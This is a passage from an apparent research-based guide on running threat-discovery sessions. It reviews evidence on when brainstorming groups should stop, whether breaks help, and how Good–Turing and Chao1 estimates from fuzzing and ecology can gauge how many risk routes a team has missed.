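An experiment could test directly whether people stop too early. Researchers would let groups work on a realistic threat problem until they chose to stop, then randomly assign them to spend another half hour on the same problem or on a new one. Judges who did not know when each route was found would rate how plausible and how harmful it was. If the groups that stayed with the old problem found more serious routes per hour than those that moved on, they had chosen to stop too early. The sessions would need to last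 as long as real ones, because the 2015 studies ran for 20 minutes at most, and the 2016 article acknowledges that their results may not hold over hours or days.

The manufacturer could run a simpler version itself. When the room goes quiet, each employee writes down how many more routes they expect the group to find in 15 minutes. The group then continues for that long and marks the new routes on the whiteboard. After several meetings, the firm would know how far short the forecasts usually fall. Once engineers had tested the marked routes, it would also know whether any were useful.

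## Do breaks help?

When ideas slow down, a group can take a break instead of continuing or ending the session. Psychologists use the term "incubation" for setting a problem aside and returning to it later. On average, people who take a break do somewhat better than people who work for the same number of minutes without one. The evidence is weaker for the short breaks that fit into a meeting, and researchers disagree about why breaks help.

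### Equal working time

In the standard experiment, participants work on a problem for a few minutes, do something else, and then return to it. A control group works without a break. Both groups have to spend the same time working, because people who work longer usually have more ideas. A group that listed uses for a brick for two minutes before a break and two minutes after it would probably list more than a control group that stopped after two minutes, even if the break did nothing.

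Whether a break seems to help can depend on the control group. *The Effect of Break Task on Performance* (Mitchell, 1998) describes a 1988 experiment by Browne and Cruse in which people had to divide an L-shaped piece of land into four equal parts. Those who worked for ten minutes, relaxed for five and worked for another ten did better than people who worked for 20 minutes without stopping, but not reliably better than people who worked for 25 minutes. Five minutes of relaxing may therefore have helped no more than five minutes of extra work.

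The comparison with 25 minutes is the relevant one for a meeting, because a firm pays its employees during the break too. Suppose a group has $T$ minutes left and a steady pace, and a break of $b$ minutes would raise the pace afterwards by a proportion $g$. The break leads to more ideas only if

$$(1+g)(T-b) > T, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad g > \frac{b}{T-b}.$$

With 30 minutes left, a group working at a steady pace has to work 20% faster after a five-minute break to make up for the lost time. The required gain is smaller if ideas are running out, because the group loses only its last and slowest five minutes of work. If ideas ran out as quickly as they did for the dancers in Kirsh and colleagues' study, a gain of about 5% would be enough.

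### Two meta-analyses

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that people who took a break scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, and 0.65 higher on divergent thinking tasks. A randomly chosen person who took a break would therefore outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 59% of the time overall, and about 68% of the time on divergent tasks. The benefit was smaller for insight puzzles, which have one correct answer.

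Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, which is a reason not to schedule one in the first few minutes of a session. They helped less when researchers filled them with demanding work. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, analysed 195 effects from 52 studies and found an average advantage of 0.39 for taking a break (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). Unlike Sio and Ormerod, they found that the benefit did not depend on how demanding the break was. It varied with the type of hint that some researchers give with a problem, which can be helpful, irrelevant or misleading. Liu and colleagues report a stronger effect with misleading hints and conclude that breaks help people out of rigid thinking, but their abstract also calls this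 effect "more negative", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

Publication bias may make both averages too high, and Liu and colleagues' abstract mentions no check for it. *The impact of creativity training on creative performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) warns that earlier meta-analyses in that neighbouring field overlooked publication bias and study quality.

### Old objects and new ones

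People may do better after a break because they have had practice. Someone who has just listed uses for a brick knows how the task works and may do better with any object. Researchers can check this by giving people both the earlier objects and new ones after the break. Practice should help with both, whereas incubation should help only with the objects people have already thought about.

Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, used this design with 85 students and workers in China. Participants had six minutes to list unusual uses for a brick and a plastic bottle. They then spent about 15 minutes on an easy task, picking out the words in a series that matched a target. Afterwards they had 12 minutes to list uses for the brick and the bottle again, plus newspapers and chopsticks. The table shows how much their scores rose from the first round, in standard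 deviations.

| Measure | Gain on old objects | Gain on new objects | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.03 | 0.47 | .006 |
| Originality | 1.10 | 0.52 | .12 |

Practice may explain the gains on newspapers and chopsticks, because nobody had worked on those before the break. The additional gain on the brick and the bottle could come from incubation, but that gain was reliable only for fluency. Du and colleagues conclude that any incubation effect increased the number of ideas but not their quality.

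Even the gain in fluency is uncertain. Du and colleagues had no group that worked without a break, so people may have done better on the old objects simply because they were familiar with them. Participants could also divide the 12 minutes as they liked and may have spent more of that time on the brick. The originality score counted uses that fewer than 20% of people gave, so it probably rose partly because people wrote more.

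### Mind wandering and the failed replications

The best-known incubation experiment, *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012), included a group without a break. The 145 students had two minutes to list unusual uses for each of two objects. One group then continued without a break, while the other three spent 12 minutes away from the task. One of these three groups sat quietly, one did an easy task, and one did a harder version. In the easy task, digits appeared one at a time and participants said whether the occasional coloured one was odd or even. In the harder version, a coloured question mark occasionally appeared and they had to recall whether the digit before it was odd or even. All four groups then had two minutes for each of the two old objects and two new ones.

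Only the group given an easy task improved reliably more than the group without a break, and only on the old objects. The groups did not differ in fluency, so the improvement came from more unique uses. People doing the easy task also reported more mind wandering than people doing the hard one (2.47 versus 2.15 on a five-point scale), but no more deliberate thinking about the objects. Baird and colleagues concluded that simple tasks help because they let the mind wander.

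The evidence that mind wandering helps was already thin. People who sat quietly reported about as much of it (2.35) as people with the easy task, yet they did not reliably improve after their break. Baird and colleagues say this comparison is hard to interpret, since people without a task have nothing to wander from. They also measured each person's improvement as a percentage, so a few people with low first scores could have strongly influenced the averages. Going from one unique use to two counted as a 100% improvement, while going from five to six counted as 20%.

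*What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* (Murray, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies with 443 people that tried to reproduce the result. In the second study, participants listed uses for either a marble or a balloon, spent 12 minutes on an easy or a hard digit task, and then listed uses for the same object and a new one. The hard task was more difficult than the one Baird and colleagues used, because people had to remember the digit two places back. When researchers interrupted to ask what they were thinking about, people doing the easy task were thinking about something else 44% of the time, compared with 13% for the hard task. But three raters gave their later uses for the original object almost the same average score, 2.48 after the easy task and 2.51 after the hard one.

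Murray and colleagues also describe earlier studies by Smeekens and Kane and by Steindorf and colleagues that found no link between mind wandering during a break and later ideas. Du and colleagues found no link in their divergent thinking task either. Murray and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop citing the 2012 result in support of theories about mind wandering.

Their studies don't show that breaks are useless, because everyone in them took one. A study by Teng and Lien, which Du and colleagues summarise, included a group without a break. People who spent a break on the easy digit task did no better than that group. Those who spent it on a focused breathing exercise did better than those with the digit task.

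### Four explanations

If mind wandering isn't the reason, breaks may help by letting people forget wrong starts. Someone who has thought of forged invoices may keep returning to invoices, and after a break that idea comes to mind less easily. The mind may also keep working on the problem without the person noticing. The simplest explanation is that people get tired and need rest. These four explanations lead to different predictions.

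| Explanation | Best kind of break | Does it help with new questions? | Does it help people who weren't stuck on a wrong start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting wrong starts | Something unrelated | No | Hardly |
| Unconscious work | Something unrelated | No | Yes |
| Rest | Doing nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Mind wandering | An easy task | No | Yes |

Mitchell describes a 1991 study in which Smith and Blankenship tested the first account with the kind of three-word puzzle that Lucas and Nordgren also used. For "arm", "coal" and "peach", the answer was "pit". Some people saw a misleading word beside each clue, such as "leg" beside "arm". They solved fewer puzzles than the others, but did better on a second attempt if they had read a science fiction story in between. The story did not help people who had not seen the misleading words. This fits the idea that a break helps people forget, and it counts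 against unconscious work, which should have helped both groups. But each puzzle had a single answer, and a wrong start may matter less when people need many answers.

Breaks may also help people remember. Mitchell reports that Smith and Vela showed people 50 drawings of simple objects and asked them twice to write down what they had seen. People who took a break between the two tests recalled more of the drawings they had missed the first time. An employee who returns from a break might likewise recall a fraud at a previous firm that had not come to mind earlier.

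The accounts also differ on the length of the break. In *The incubation effect of creative thinking* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that if people gradually forget wrong starts, longer breaks should help more. If a wrong assumption disappears once people turn their attention elsewhere, length shouldn't matter. They also describe work in which a medium-length break was best. The evidence on length is sparse. In a 1992 anagram experiment, which Mitchell also describes, people found more solutions after a 24-hour gap than with no gap, but a 20-minute gap did not reliably help.

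To separate the accounts, an experiment would need to mislead half of the participants, vary both the length of the break and what people do in it, test old and new questions, and include a group that works for the same time without a break. None of the experiments above does all of this. So far, the results count most against the rest account, at least in sessions of a few minutes, and against the mind-wandering account.

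### Two minutes in the middle of a session

The breaks in most of these experiments lasted longer than the work. Mitchell studied a more practical case in Paul Paulus's laboratory at the University of Texas at Arlington. Students working alone spoke their ideas into a tape recorder for two ten-minute periods, with a two-minute break between them. They named the benefits and difficulties that would follow if everyone had an extra thumb on each hand. Like Hass and Beaty's question about people who need no sleep, this task is closer to a threat-discovery session than listing uses for a brick is. The table covers the 61 students who had never taken part in a brainstorming experiment. The first column of numbers is calculated from Mitchell's totals.

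| What students did in the two minutes | Ideas in the first ten minutes | Ideas in the last ten | Ideas in the last twelve, including the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the question and rules again | 42.3 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Sat quietly | 55.8 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Wrote ideas down instead of speaking | 44.8 | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| Named an object for each letter of the alphabet | 35.1 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Continued speaking, with no break | 35.9 | 11.4 | 17.1 |

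In the last ten minutes, students in the first three rows had almost three times as many ideas as those without a break. But by then the students without a break had worked two minutes longer and used up more of their ideas. Over the last twelve minutes, which include the two minutes the other students lost to the break, the differences were no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). They were not significant over the whole session either.

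The groups also differed before anyone took a break. Students who later sat quietly had 20 more ideas in the first ten minutes than those who worked straight through, so part of their later lead did not come from resting. Comparing each group with its own start is fairer. Students who heard the question again had 79% as many ideas in the last twelve minutes as in the first ten, against 58% for those who sat quietly and 47% for those without a break. Only ten students heard the question again, but rereading it aloud takes a facilitator almost no effort.

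The kind of break made no reliable difference among the 45 students who had taken part in such experiments before. Employees who often attend brainstorming meetings may therefore gain less than Mitchell's beginners did.

A later paper from the same laboratory, *Effects of Task Instructions and Brief Breaks on Brainstorming* (Paulus, Nakui and colleagues, 2006), found a small benefit from brief breaks when people working alone wrote their ideas on paper. The benefit shrank or disappeared when people typed them. The theory that breaks help people forget wrong starts does not readily explain this difference.

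Very short pauses may not help. Mitchell cites a 1996 experiment by Offner, Kramer and Winter in which groups brainstormed for 15 minutes with four pauses of either 15 seconds or one minute. The pauses did not increase the number of ideas.

### Breaks for a whole group

Taking a break together may work differently from taking one alone. In *Off-task social breaks and group creativity*, Breslin (2019) divided 180 students into 36 groups of five. Each group spent ten minutes listing uses for a coat hanger, a sheet of paper or a paper cup, and five minutes choosing its best ideas. Some groups had a five-minute break. Every group then returned to its object to find new uses. Breslin measured originality by how rarely an idea appeared across all groups.

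| What groups did in the five minutes | Gain in originality in the second round |
|---|---|
| Sorted toy bricks by colour, each person taking one colour | 46% |
| No break | 39% |
| Built a tower from toy bricks | 27% |
| Sat in silence with their eyes closed | 12% |

In Breslin's experiment, which had nine groups in each condition, groups that took a silent break did worse than groups that had no break (*p* = 0.03). Breslin suggests that silence interrupts the way a group has learned to work together. The data don't support Breslin's conclusion that breaks help when everyone takes part in a shared activity, since the difference between groups that sorted bricks and groups that had no break could easily be chance (*p* = 0.84). Even the groups without a break stopped finding ideas for five minutes to choose their favourites, so the experiment compares a longer pause with a shorter one.

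No kind of break changed how many ideas the groups had. They averaged 26 ideas in the first round and 21 in the second. Later ideas were also rated less feasible, averaging 2.77 out of 5 compared with 3.24 for earlier ones. For the appliance manufacturer, this would mean checking more carefully whether each step in a route found after a break could really happen.

A break may also encourage people to try new categories of ideas, though the evidence is slight. According to officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, a trade newsletter, Carruthers described in a talk interrupting 75 people for five minutes while they listed unusual uses for an object. After the interruption, a higher proportion of their ideas came from new categories. That proportion fell during Kleinkorres and colleagues' ten-minute tasks, which had no interruption.

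For a meeting, the most useful of these experiments may be one Kirkwood ran in 1984, which Mitchell summarises. Groups of four discussed problems for 30 minutes. Some stayed with one problem throughout, while others spent the middle ten minutes on a second problem and then returned to the first. The groups that switched did better, but only if the second problem was unlike the first, even though they spent 20 minutes on the original problem instead of 30.

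The manufacturer's employees could use this by listing routes to harm until the first long lull, then spending ten minutes on an unrelated agenda item. The facilitator would then read the question aloud again, and the group would return to the purchasing agent. Since they had to discuss the other item anyway, the break would add almost no working time.

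## What changes when people prepare alone or meet again?

When people prepare alone before a meeting, the more original ideas can come at the start of the discussion, which reverses the usual order. Meeting again on another day can add ideas that a single meeting missed, but researchers have studied this much less, and the most careful evidence comes from memory tests.

### Six minutes alone, twelve together

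Ahn, Van Swol and colleagues (2023), in *Innovative ideas desire earlier communication*, found the reversal in groups whose members wrote down ideas alone before meeting. Ahn's doctoral dissertation, *A Systems Model of Ideation* (2022), describes the experiment in more detail.

In groups of three, 231 students at a university in the American Midwest had to invent the best backpack in the world for college students. Each student first spent six minutes alone writing ideas on sticky notes, one per note. The group then met for 12 minutes with a trained facilitator, who put each note on a whiteboard while its author explained it. Students were told to keep thinking of new ideas as they listened. Ahn chose this arrangement because people in companies usually think about a problem alone before they take it to colleagues.

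Trained raters scored each idea from 1 to 4 for originality, usefulness and feasibility, and a score of 3 or 4 counted as good. They also sorted the ideas into 21 categories, such as hygiene (a hand sanitiser dispenser) and safety (a panic button). The server filled up and deleted 22 of the 77 recordings, so the timing results come from 55 groups.

| Minutes of the meeting | Ideas per person | Share original | Share original, useful and feasible | New categories per group |
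|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5.89 | 60% | 35% | 10.62 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.47 | 54% | 29% | 2.65 |
| 7 to 9 | 2.65 | 51% | 26% | 0.96 |
| 10 to 12 | 2.14 | 46% | 24% | 1.10 |

The number of original ideas per person fell from 3.52 in the first three minutes to 0.95 in the last three. Most of this drop happened because people ran out of ideas, as they usually do. If 60% of the ideas had been original throughout, each person would still have had only about 1.3 original ideas in the last three minutes. The share of ideas that were original also fell, which is unusual because originality rises or stays level in most other studies.

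The scoring makes it hard to say what happened to the best ideas. More than half of all ideas counted as original, so the standard was low. After the meeting, the students picked their three best ideas, first individually and then as a group, and Ahn left the selected ideas out of these counts. The real fall was therefore steeper than the table shows if the students mostly picked ideas from the first few minutes, and gentler if they mostly picked late ones. Ahn also doesn't mention hiding the timing of each idea from the raters.

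The number of new categories dropped sharply, then levelled off at about one per group every three minutes. Ahn reports that the rate stayed reliably above one, but the test (*p* = 0.87) only failed to show that it had fallen below one. The average group had covered about 15 of the 21 categories by the end, so few were left to find. A late idea from a new category may still be worth more to a threat-discovery team than another good idea of a familiar kind. But each late category took three people about three minutes, or nine minutes of working time, compared with less than one minute at the start.

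In 36 of the groups, the facilitator added the rule "Stay focused on the topic" and called it the most important one. Students in those groups had about 17 ideas each, compared with 14 in the others, and their ideas covered more categories. During the meeting, this advantage appeared only in the first three minutes.

### Why the best ideas came first

Ahn offers two reasons why people may start a meeting with their better ideas. They may remember those ideas more easily, or they may want to look competent in front of the others by sharing their most impressive ideas first. Both reasons depend on people already having a stock of ideas and choosing what to say first.

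If so, the order in the meeting is weak evidence of how ideas develop. Students produced about 15.5 ideas each in the whole experiment (3,570 in total) and voiced about 15.2 each during the 12 minutes, so the meeting counts must include the notes they had written beforehand. The students may have moved from common to rare ideas, as usual, during their six minutes alone, and then mainly read out the results in the meeting.

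The two orders can coexist. Suppose someone brings nine prepared ideas, voices the better ones first, and has six new ideas during the meeting.

| Quarter of the meeting | Prepared ideas voiced | Share original | New ideas | Share original | Share original overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 70% | 1 | 30% | 63% |
| Second | 3 | 60% | 1 | 34% | 54% |
| Third | 1 | 50% | 2 | 38% | 42% |
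| Fourth | 0 | – | 2 | 42% | 42% |

The new ideas become steadily more original, as they would in an ordinary session, but the overall share falls because the prepared ideas run out. Ahn's figures could come from a process like this one, or from groups whose new ideas really did get worse.

This experiment can't show which of these possibilities is right, because every group prepared alone and the published averages don't separate prepared ideas from new ones. Researchers could separate them by collecting the notes before the meeting, putting them all on the whiteboard, and counting only what people add afterwards. They would also need some groups that met without preparing.

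The two readings lead to different advice about meeting length. Ahn and colleagues conclude that a fairly short meeting is enough after individual preparation, and that decision makers should look first at the ideas people share early. If the meeting mostly collects finished lists, it can still be short, but the falling quality of the ideas is not evidence that people have stopped having good new ones. In that case, an organiser who cuts the meeting should give people more time to think elsewhere.

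Six minutes is also very little preparation. Lucas and Nordgren's students still had plenty of ideas after ten minutes, so Ahn's students had probably not run out when the meeting began. Ahn acknowledges that the experiment did not reproduce a common situation in companies, where somebody works on a problem for a long time, gets stuck, and then calls a meeting.

If eight employees at the appliance manufacturer each brought six routes and took a minute to explain each one, they would spend 48 minutes of their hour reading out lists. The routes would come more and more slowly towards the end, and the group might conclude that it had run out when it had barely started to think together. If the employees send in their lists the day before, the facilitator can remove the duplicates and put the rest on the whiteboard, which leaves the whole hour for routes that nobody brought.

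### Alternating between solo and group work

Preparing alone and then meeting is the simplest way to combine solitary and group work. In another part of the dissertation, Ahn compared 36 groups that did this with 14 sets of three students who worked alone throughout. The students who worked alone had more ideas, and more useful and original ones. Those who met found the task more attractive and the goal clearer, and picked more useful ideas as their best.

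Ahn cites a similar result from Rotter and Portugal (1969), who had people work alone, together, alone and then together, or together and then alone. Both mixed arrangements led to more ideas than working together throughout, but fewer than working alone throughout.

Later, Korde and Paulus (2017) ran three experiments comparing individual work, group work and alternating between the two. Alternating produced the most ideas, according to the abstract quoted in Utley's *Alternate Solo & Team*. In an experiment from Korde's dissertation, *Hyrbid Brainwriting* [sic], people who started alone and then alternated had reliably more ideas than people who only worked alone. Starting alone was slightly better than starting with the group.

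The use of writing probably explains much of the disagreement. In these later experiments, group members exchanged ideas on paper, so nobody had to wait for a turn. In Ahn's experiment, one student had to explain a note while the other two listened. Ahn suggests the same explanation and adds that the students who met lost time sharing ideas they had already written. A firm that wants to alternate between working alone and meeting should therefore keep the group rounds in writing where possible, or keep the spoken rounds short.

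In sessions that alternate group and solo rounds, the solo round after a group round is the useful one for timing. An employee who hears a colleague mention forged invoices may think of a related idea but forget it while others talk. A few quiet minutes afterwards would give the employee time to write it down.

### Four days at a research laboratory

Organisations can also leave a question open for several days. Dornburg, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *Improving Human Effectiveness for Extreme-Scale Problem Solving*, tested this at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy research laboratory. The laboratory's president wanted ideas about how employees come to identify with their workplace, how to balance management with employees' freedom to act, and what helps leaders develop. Of the 120 people who signed up for the website, 69 contributed ideas. Thirty of them could see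 and build on each other's ideas, and the other 39 worked alone.

People had the most ideas on the first day. Two raters scored the ideas on a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared each person's best idea from each day. Originality did not change reliably over the four days (*p* = 0.45), and neither did feasibility or effectiveness. People who worked alone scored higher on originality than those in the group (4.71 against 3.66).

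The result on originality is mildly encouraging. People had more ideas on the first day, and so more chances to produce a very good one, yet their best ideas on later days were not reliably worse. But few people came back. The researchers asked all 69 people to contribute daily, which would have produced 276 daily scores. Judging from the statistics, there were only about 91. Those who returned may have been the most interested or the most inventive.

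The drop after the first day may have happened because people were busy or lost interest, so it doesn't show that they had run out of ideas. The website was also awkward to use, and group members couldn't tell which posts were new. One participant suggested that a facilitator could have raised more points when ideas slowed after two days. An open website seems a poor substitute for a second session at a fixed time, at least without someone to bring people back.

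### What memory tests add

Memory researchers have studied repeated attempts under better control. People who try several times to recall the same material often recall more in total on later attempts, even without feedback, an effect called hypermnesia. Hirsch, Kliegl and Bäuml (2026), in *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format*, put the usual improvement at just two to five percentage points.

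That small figure is the net result of larger gains and losses. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' experiments, 44 students learned 15 words, waited half an hour and then tried to recall them three times, with three minutes of arithmetic between attempts. The first letter of each word appeared for six seconds as a hint. On the second attempt, students recalled an average of 2.11 words they had missed on the first, and lost 0.57 they had recalled. On the third, they gained another 1.14 and lost 0.39.

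A group that writes its ideas down keeps everything from the first sitting, so only the gains matter. The gains in this experiment may be unusually large because a student who remembered a word after the seven-second limit had to wait until the next attempt to say it.

The benefit may come entirely from the extra time. In *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia*, Roediger and Thorpe (1978) gave one group three short recall tests and another a single test of the same total length. The first group improved from one test to the next, but recalled no more distinct items overall than the second. In another experiment, people recalled additional items even after a long recall period.

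A delay by itself doesn't seem to help. Roediger and Payne, in *Hypermnesia*, showed 120 students 60 pictures and varied both the delay and the number of tests. A longer delay before the first test made no difference, but students recalled more when they had already taken more tests.

The best interval between attempts is unclear. According to *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, people generally improve when intervals are short and forget when intervals are long. Hirsch and colleagues cite work in which longer intervals led to more improvement, so the answer may depend on what counts as long.

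### One long meeting or two short ones

None of these experiments on ideas compared one long session with several shorter ones that add up to the same time. Roediger and Thorpe's result suggests that splitting the time would make little difference, but their participants were recalling a fixed list, whereas people listing threats could think of new ones between sessions.

By a rough calculation, a second meeting would need to add little to be worthwhile. Suppose a group could find at most 20 routes and ran out of them at the pace of Kirsh and colleagues' dancers. In a one-hour meeting, the group would find 19.8 routes on Bousfield and Sedgewick's curve, or 16.4 on the hyperbola that levels off more gradually. If it met for two half hours instead and lost five minutes getting back into the problem, it would find 19.7 or 16.2. Splitting the hour would lose at most about a quarter of a route,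 so it would be worthwhile if the days between the meetings added more than that on average, ignoring the effort of gathering eight people twice.

New information is the most plausible source of extra routes. After the first meeting, the manufacturer's employees go back to work with the purchasing agent in mind. An employee in purchasing phones two switch suppliers about a late delivery, and both blame the same factory. Nobody could have learned this by thinking longer in the first meeting, but the employee can report it at a second one.

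## How can a team estimate what it has not yet thought of?

A team can roughly estimate how many routes it has missed by having its members write lists separately and then counting how many lists each route appears on. Few routes probably remain if most appear on several lists, and many if most appear on only one. The estimate covers only what people like those on the team could think of, and with eight people it is imprecise. But it is based on a count, whereas people's sense of having run out is often wrong. The appliance manufacturer could use it to decide whether to hold a second meeting.

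### Three stop rules

Most meetings end at a fixed time. This lets everyone plan, and the rule is the same whether the group is tired or enthusiastic. But an hour may be too long for a narrow question and much too short for a broad one, and the organiser can't tell which from the clock.

A team can instead stop after a set number of minutes without a new route. Interview researchers similarly stop recruiting when the latest interviews bring up no new themes, a point they call saturation. This rule adjusts to the question, but a short lull is weak evidence that ideas have run out. If new routes arrive independently at a pace of $r$ per minute, the chance that none arrives in $m$ minutes is $e^{-rm}$. Suppose the manufacturer's employees want to continue as long as they can expect a new route every ten minutes. A group working at exactly that pace has a 61% chance of going five minutes without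 one. To bring the chance below 5%, the group would have to wait 30 minutes without a new route, which costs the firm 200 euros in staff time.

Software testers have the same difficulty. Many use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software to see whether it crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, describes a stop rule in a popular fuzzer called AFL. AFL works through its collection of inputs repeatedly, and from the hundredth round it can end the test after a full round without a new path (a sequence of steps through the software's code). In Böhme's experiments, the rule would have ended the test of OpenSSL, a program for encrypting data, after six hours, when the fuzzer had found 1,041 paths. By 100 hours, it had found 1,444. With ffmpeg, which processes video, the rule would have let the test run past 48 hours, although the next 52 hours added only about a dozen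 paths to the 2,554 already found.

A team can also stop when its estimate of what remains falls below some level. Böhme makes this estimate with a method from ecology that uses the number of repeats. He avoids estimating from a fitted curve, because curves that fit equally well can have very different ceilings.

### Counting repeats

An ecologist catches $N$ animals and sorts them into species. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, worked out how likely the next animal is to belong to a species that is not yet in the sample. If $f_1$ is the number of species that the ecologist has caught exactly once, the chance is about

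$$\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

Good credits the mathematician Alan Turing with the basic formula, so statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Good also suggested applying the method to an author's vocabulary or to chess openings.

To see why it works, suppose we set aside one of the $N$ animals at random. The chance that its species is missing from the rest of the sample is $f_1/N$, because $f_1$ of the animals belong to species caught only once. The next animal caught is in almost the same position, so the chance that its species is new is about $f_1/N$.

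In a threat-discovery session, each appearance of a route on someone's list counts as one mention. Suppose the eight employees each list routes to serious loss from the purchasing agent before they meet, and the facilitator counts 60 mentions of 30 different routes.

| Lists that include the route | Routes | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 12 |
| Two | 6 | 12 |
| Three | 12 | 36 |
| Total | 30 | 60 |

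The chance that the next mention is a new route is about 12/60, or 20%. Each of the eight employees' lists has an average of 1.5 routes that no other list has (12/8), so a ninth employee with a similar background would probably add one or two.

The 20% describes how fast new routes are coming, but not how many are left. The missing 20% could consist of ten fairly unlikely routes or ten thousand extremely unlikely ones. For this reason, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, explain, the statistician Anne Chao argued in 1984 against giving a single best guess for the total and proposed a lower bound. Ecologists call it Chao1. If $S$ is the number of species seen so far, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers seen once and twice, the total is at least about

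$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

For the workshop, this gives $30 + 144/12 = 42$, so the employees have missed at least 12 routes that people like them would sometimes name.

The bound follows from comparing neighbouring counts. Suppose every route had the same expected number of mentions, $\lambda$, and the actual numbers varied by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Then $f_1$ would be $\lambda$ times the number of routes with no mentions, $f_0$, and $2f_2$ would be $\lambda$ times $f_1$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives $f_0 = f_1^2/(2f_2)$. In reality, some routes are much easier to think of than others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $f_0$ is then larger than the formula gives, because very unlikely routes add to $f_0$ but hardly at all to $f_1$ or $f_2$.

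Efron and Thisted (1976) applied similar reasoning to Shakespeare. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once and 4,343 appear twice. Chao1 gives a lower bound of about 23,800 for the number of other words he knew. Efron and Thisted used a different method and got a lower bound of about 35,000. They state that "no upper bound is possible".

The same counts can forecast the return on more work. Böhme gives a formula from ecology for the number of new species in $m$ further observations:

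$$f_0\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{f_1}{N f_0 + f_1}\right)^m\right].$$

With $f_0 = 12$, four more employees who write 30 mentions between them would add about 4.7 new routes. Eight would double the original sample and add about 7.5. Ecologists advise against forecasting beyond double the original sample.

If the four employees spend 15 minutes each, they cost the firm about 50 euros. At 20,000 euros for a serious route, their lists pay off if more than about one in 1,900 new routes is serious. The break-even rate for keeping the whole group another half hour was one in 300.

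### How rough the numbers are

Good notes that his results apply better when $f_1$ is large, and the workshop's $f_1$ is only 12. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 35% for the 20% estimate, and the interval for the Chao1 figure of 42 is about 33 to 75. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013), a paper on counting microbe species, describes this kind of uncertainty as intrinsically large.

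How the facilitator sorts the routes can matter even more. In the table, the facilitator either discovers that six of the routes named once are really three routes in different words, or decides that three of the routes named twice are really six different ones.

| Sorting | Routes | Named once | Named twice | Chance that the next mention is new | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges three pairs | 27 | 6 | 9 | 10% | 29 |
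| Original | 30 | 12 | 6 | 20% | 42 |
| Splits three routes | 33 | 18 | 3 | 30% | 87 |

Three small decisions in either direction about how to sort routes move Chao1 from 29 to 87. People do disagree this much, as Bangash and colleagues' two assistants did. The Good–Turing figure is less sensitive and is the better guide to stopping. The team should still agree on how to sort routes before calculating either figure, since a facilitator who wants to finish early could merge a few routes to justify stopping.

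Each employee names a route at most once, so the 60 mentions are not independent draws. The facilitator can allow for this by treating each list as a single observation. A version of Chao's formula for this case multiplies the added term by $(t-1)/t$, where $t$ is the number of lists. With eight lists, the estimate is $30 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times 12 = 40.5$ routes.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, suggest a check on such estimates. The choice of unit shouldn't matter much, so testers can repeat the calculation with larger units and see whether the estimate changes. Their paper is a study plan and has no results yet. If the manufacturer merged its eight lists into four random pairs, the estimate would typically be about 36 instead of 40.5, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

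### Separate lists, and people who were not invited

The method fails if the employees build one list together. Once forged invoices are on the whiteboard, nobody proposes them again, so every route has exactly one mention. With 30 routes, the Good–Turing estimate is 30/30, or 100%, however thoroughly the group has searched. When no route is mentioned exactly twice, Chao1 takes the form $S + f_1(f_1-1)/2$, which here gives at least 465 routes.

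Influence before the session distorts the result in the opposite direction. If a manager opens the workshop with a talk about invoice fraud, invoices will turn up on almost every list. The overlap then comes from the talk, so the estimate of what remains will be too low. The employees should therefore write their lists before they see the firm's existing list of risks or discuss the agent with one another.

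Ideas from one person can also come in clusters. An IT employee who once dealt with a break-in may list three related routes that nobody else lists, and the formula counts them as three pieces of evidence that many routes are missing. Software testers have a similar problem, because an input that reaches one new piece of code usually reaches several. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found that the usual Good–Turing calculation greatly overestimates the chance of finding something new, partly for this reason. A tester who waited for that estimate to fall below a set threshold would waste seven times as much time as one who used the paper's corrected version, which had a median error one-fifth as large. As a simple correction, the facilitator could count the IT employee's three routes as one, which would lower $f_1$ from 12 to 10.

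No correction can account for the ideas of people who are absent. Liyanage and Böhme's team point out that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that its inputs can never reach, so estimates cover only the code it can reach. Testers can extend that reach by changing the starting inputs or the small program that passes them on, and an organiser can extend the range of ideas by inviting different people. The 42 routes are ones that employees in purchasing, finance and IT might name. If none of them knows how factories make switches, an engineer from a supplier might list ten routes that the others had no chance of naming, and no one could have inferred those routes from the eight lists.

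The manufacturer can test for this by asking one outsider, the supplier's engineer, to write a list. A ninth colleague of the usual kind would add about 1.5 new routes, with about a 2% chance of adding five or more. If the engineer adds five, the estimate probably doesn't cover what engineers know, and the firm should ask more engineers for lists.

### How accurate the estimates have been in software testing

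Testers can check an estimate by letting the fuzzer keep running and seeing what else it finds. Böhme tested six widely used programs, with ten runs of 100 hours for each. The table shows averages over the ten runs. The estimated total is the number of paths found after six hours divided by Böhme's estimate of the share found.

| Program | Paths found after 6 hours | Total estimated at 6 hours | Paths found after 100 hours |
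|---|---|---|---|
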